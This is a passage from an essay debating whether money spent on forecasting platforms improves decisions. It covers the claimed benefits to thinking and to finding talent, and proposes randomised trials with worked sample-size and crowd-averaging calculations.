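Other defenders said the benefit is too widely spread to show up in any one decision. *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded*, a reply posted within days, argues that hundreds of thousands of Manifold users have made slightly better choices and learned to think more concretely. Abramovitch replied that this was the original hope, and that people kept asserting it without evidence. He added that he was no better at forecasting when he left Manifold than when he joined. His experience alone is weak evidence, especially since he was already good when he joined, but he had practised more than almost anyone.

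A LessWrong user's public example was the 2016 US election, before which several news organisations gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning. The user credited prediction markets with making such figures rarer. But markets had her at 83% and 91% that October, and shortly before the vote the *New York Times* model gave her 84% and Nate Silver's gave her 68%. This suggests that markets also overestimated her chances, though they were small and had tight betting limits, so the comparison doesn't show how today's markets would have done.

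The Founders Pledge employee made a more plausible case that forecasting improves thinking. While investigating a grant to start a forecasting team at a security think tank, the employee found that almost everyone valued the process of writing a clear question, finding out where colleagues disagreed and breaking the problem into parts, and saw the forecasts as a by-product. If that is right, donors who pay for more precise forecasts have been paying for the wrong thing. The employee knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%.

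Several people said that forecasting sites help find talent. Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, went on to work at METR, and Lifland and Peter Wildeford both became influential in AI policy after building strong forecasting records. A lawyer wrote that without his Metaculus record he would never have worked with Epoch AI, where he helped write a report on robot manufacturing. Abramovitch thought that fewer than 25 people had got roles this way, and probably only five to ten. If finding talent were the only benefit, $50 million would work out at $2 million to $10 million a person. He also suspected that many of them would have succeeded anyway. The lawyer is a good counterexample, because Epoch AI would have had no reason to notice him for his legal work.

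### What a fair test would look like

The most direct test would give forecasts to some decision-makers and withhold them from others at random. Suppose a foundation repeatedly chooses between two projects, and half of the projects it picks succeed. Forecasts change its choice one time in ten, and when they do, they raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%. Averaged over all its choices, the success rate rises only from 50% to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

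n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

choices, which comes to about 4,350 per group, or 8,700 in all. No foundation makes that many comparable grants.

In a better design, the staff would first write down which project they prefer and what forecast would change their minds. An outside team would then collect forecasts for every choice, pick out the cases where the forecast would change the decision, and show the staff the forecast in half of them. The comparison would now be between 50% and 80%, which needs only 36 cases in each group. If one choice in ten qualifies, 720 choices would be enough.

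Even that is a lot. Open Philanthropy's write-ups contained three to eight predictions each, so its 2,850 predictions imply roughly 350 to 950 grants over six years. A large funder could run the experiment, but it would take years, plus the time needed for the projects to succeed or fail. The funder could find out much sooner whether forecasts change decisions at all by comparing what staff planned before and after seeing the forecasts.

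The other group should also get some advice, because the realistic alternative to a tournament is a few conversations. Abramovitch thought that asking three smart people would be more useful than asking a crowd. Vivalt reported that averaging many forecasts in her research cut the mean squared error by about 60%. If a large crowd removes nearly all the error that averaging can remove, the share left with n people is roughly

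0.4 + 0.6/n

With three people, 60% of the error remains, so they provide two-thirds of the benefit of a large crowd. With ten, 46% remains. This partly supports Abramovitch, but Vivalt added that statistical adjustments removed about 60% of the remaining error, and three colleagues could not have worked out those adjustments on their own.

Randomisation won't work for a one-off decision, such as whether an AI company should tighten its safety policy. In such cases, the best available evidence would be a written record of what the company intended before it saw the forecast and what it did afterwards. An outsider could inspect this record in confidence. Both sides seemed open to this. Abramovitch had offered to sign an agreement, and Vivalt was willing to describe private cases to an independent observer.

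Vivalt was also preparing a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in the field, and knew of no earlier one. She said that if economists were not using forecasts more in the spring of 2027 than a year earlier, she would take it as evidence that Abramovitch was right.
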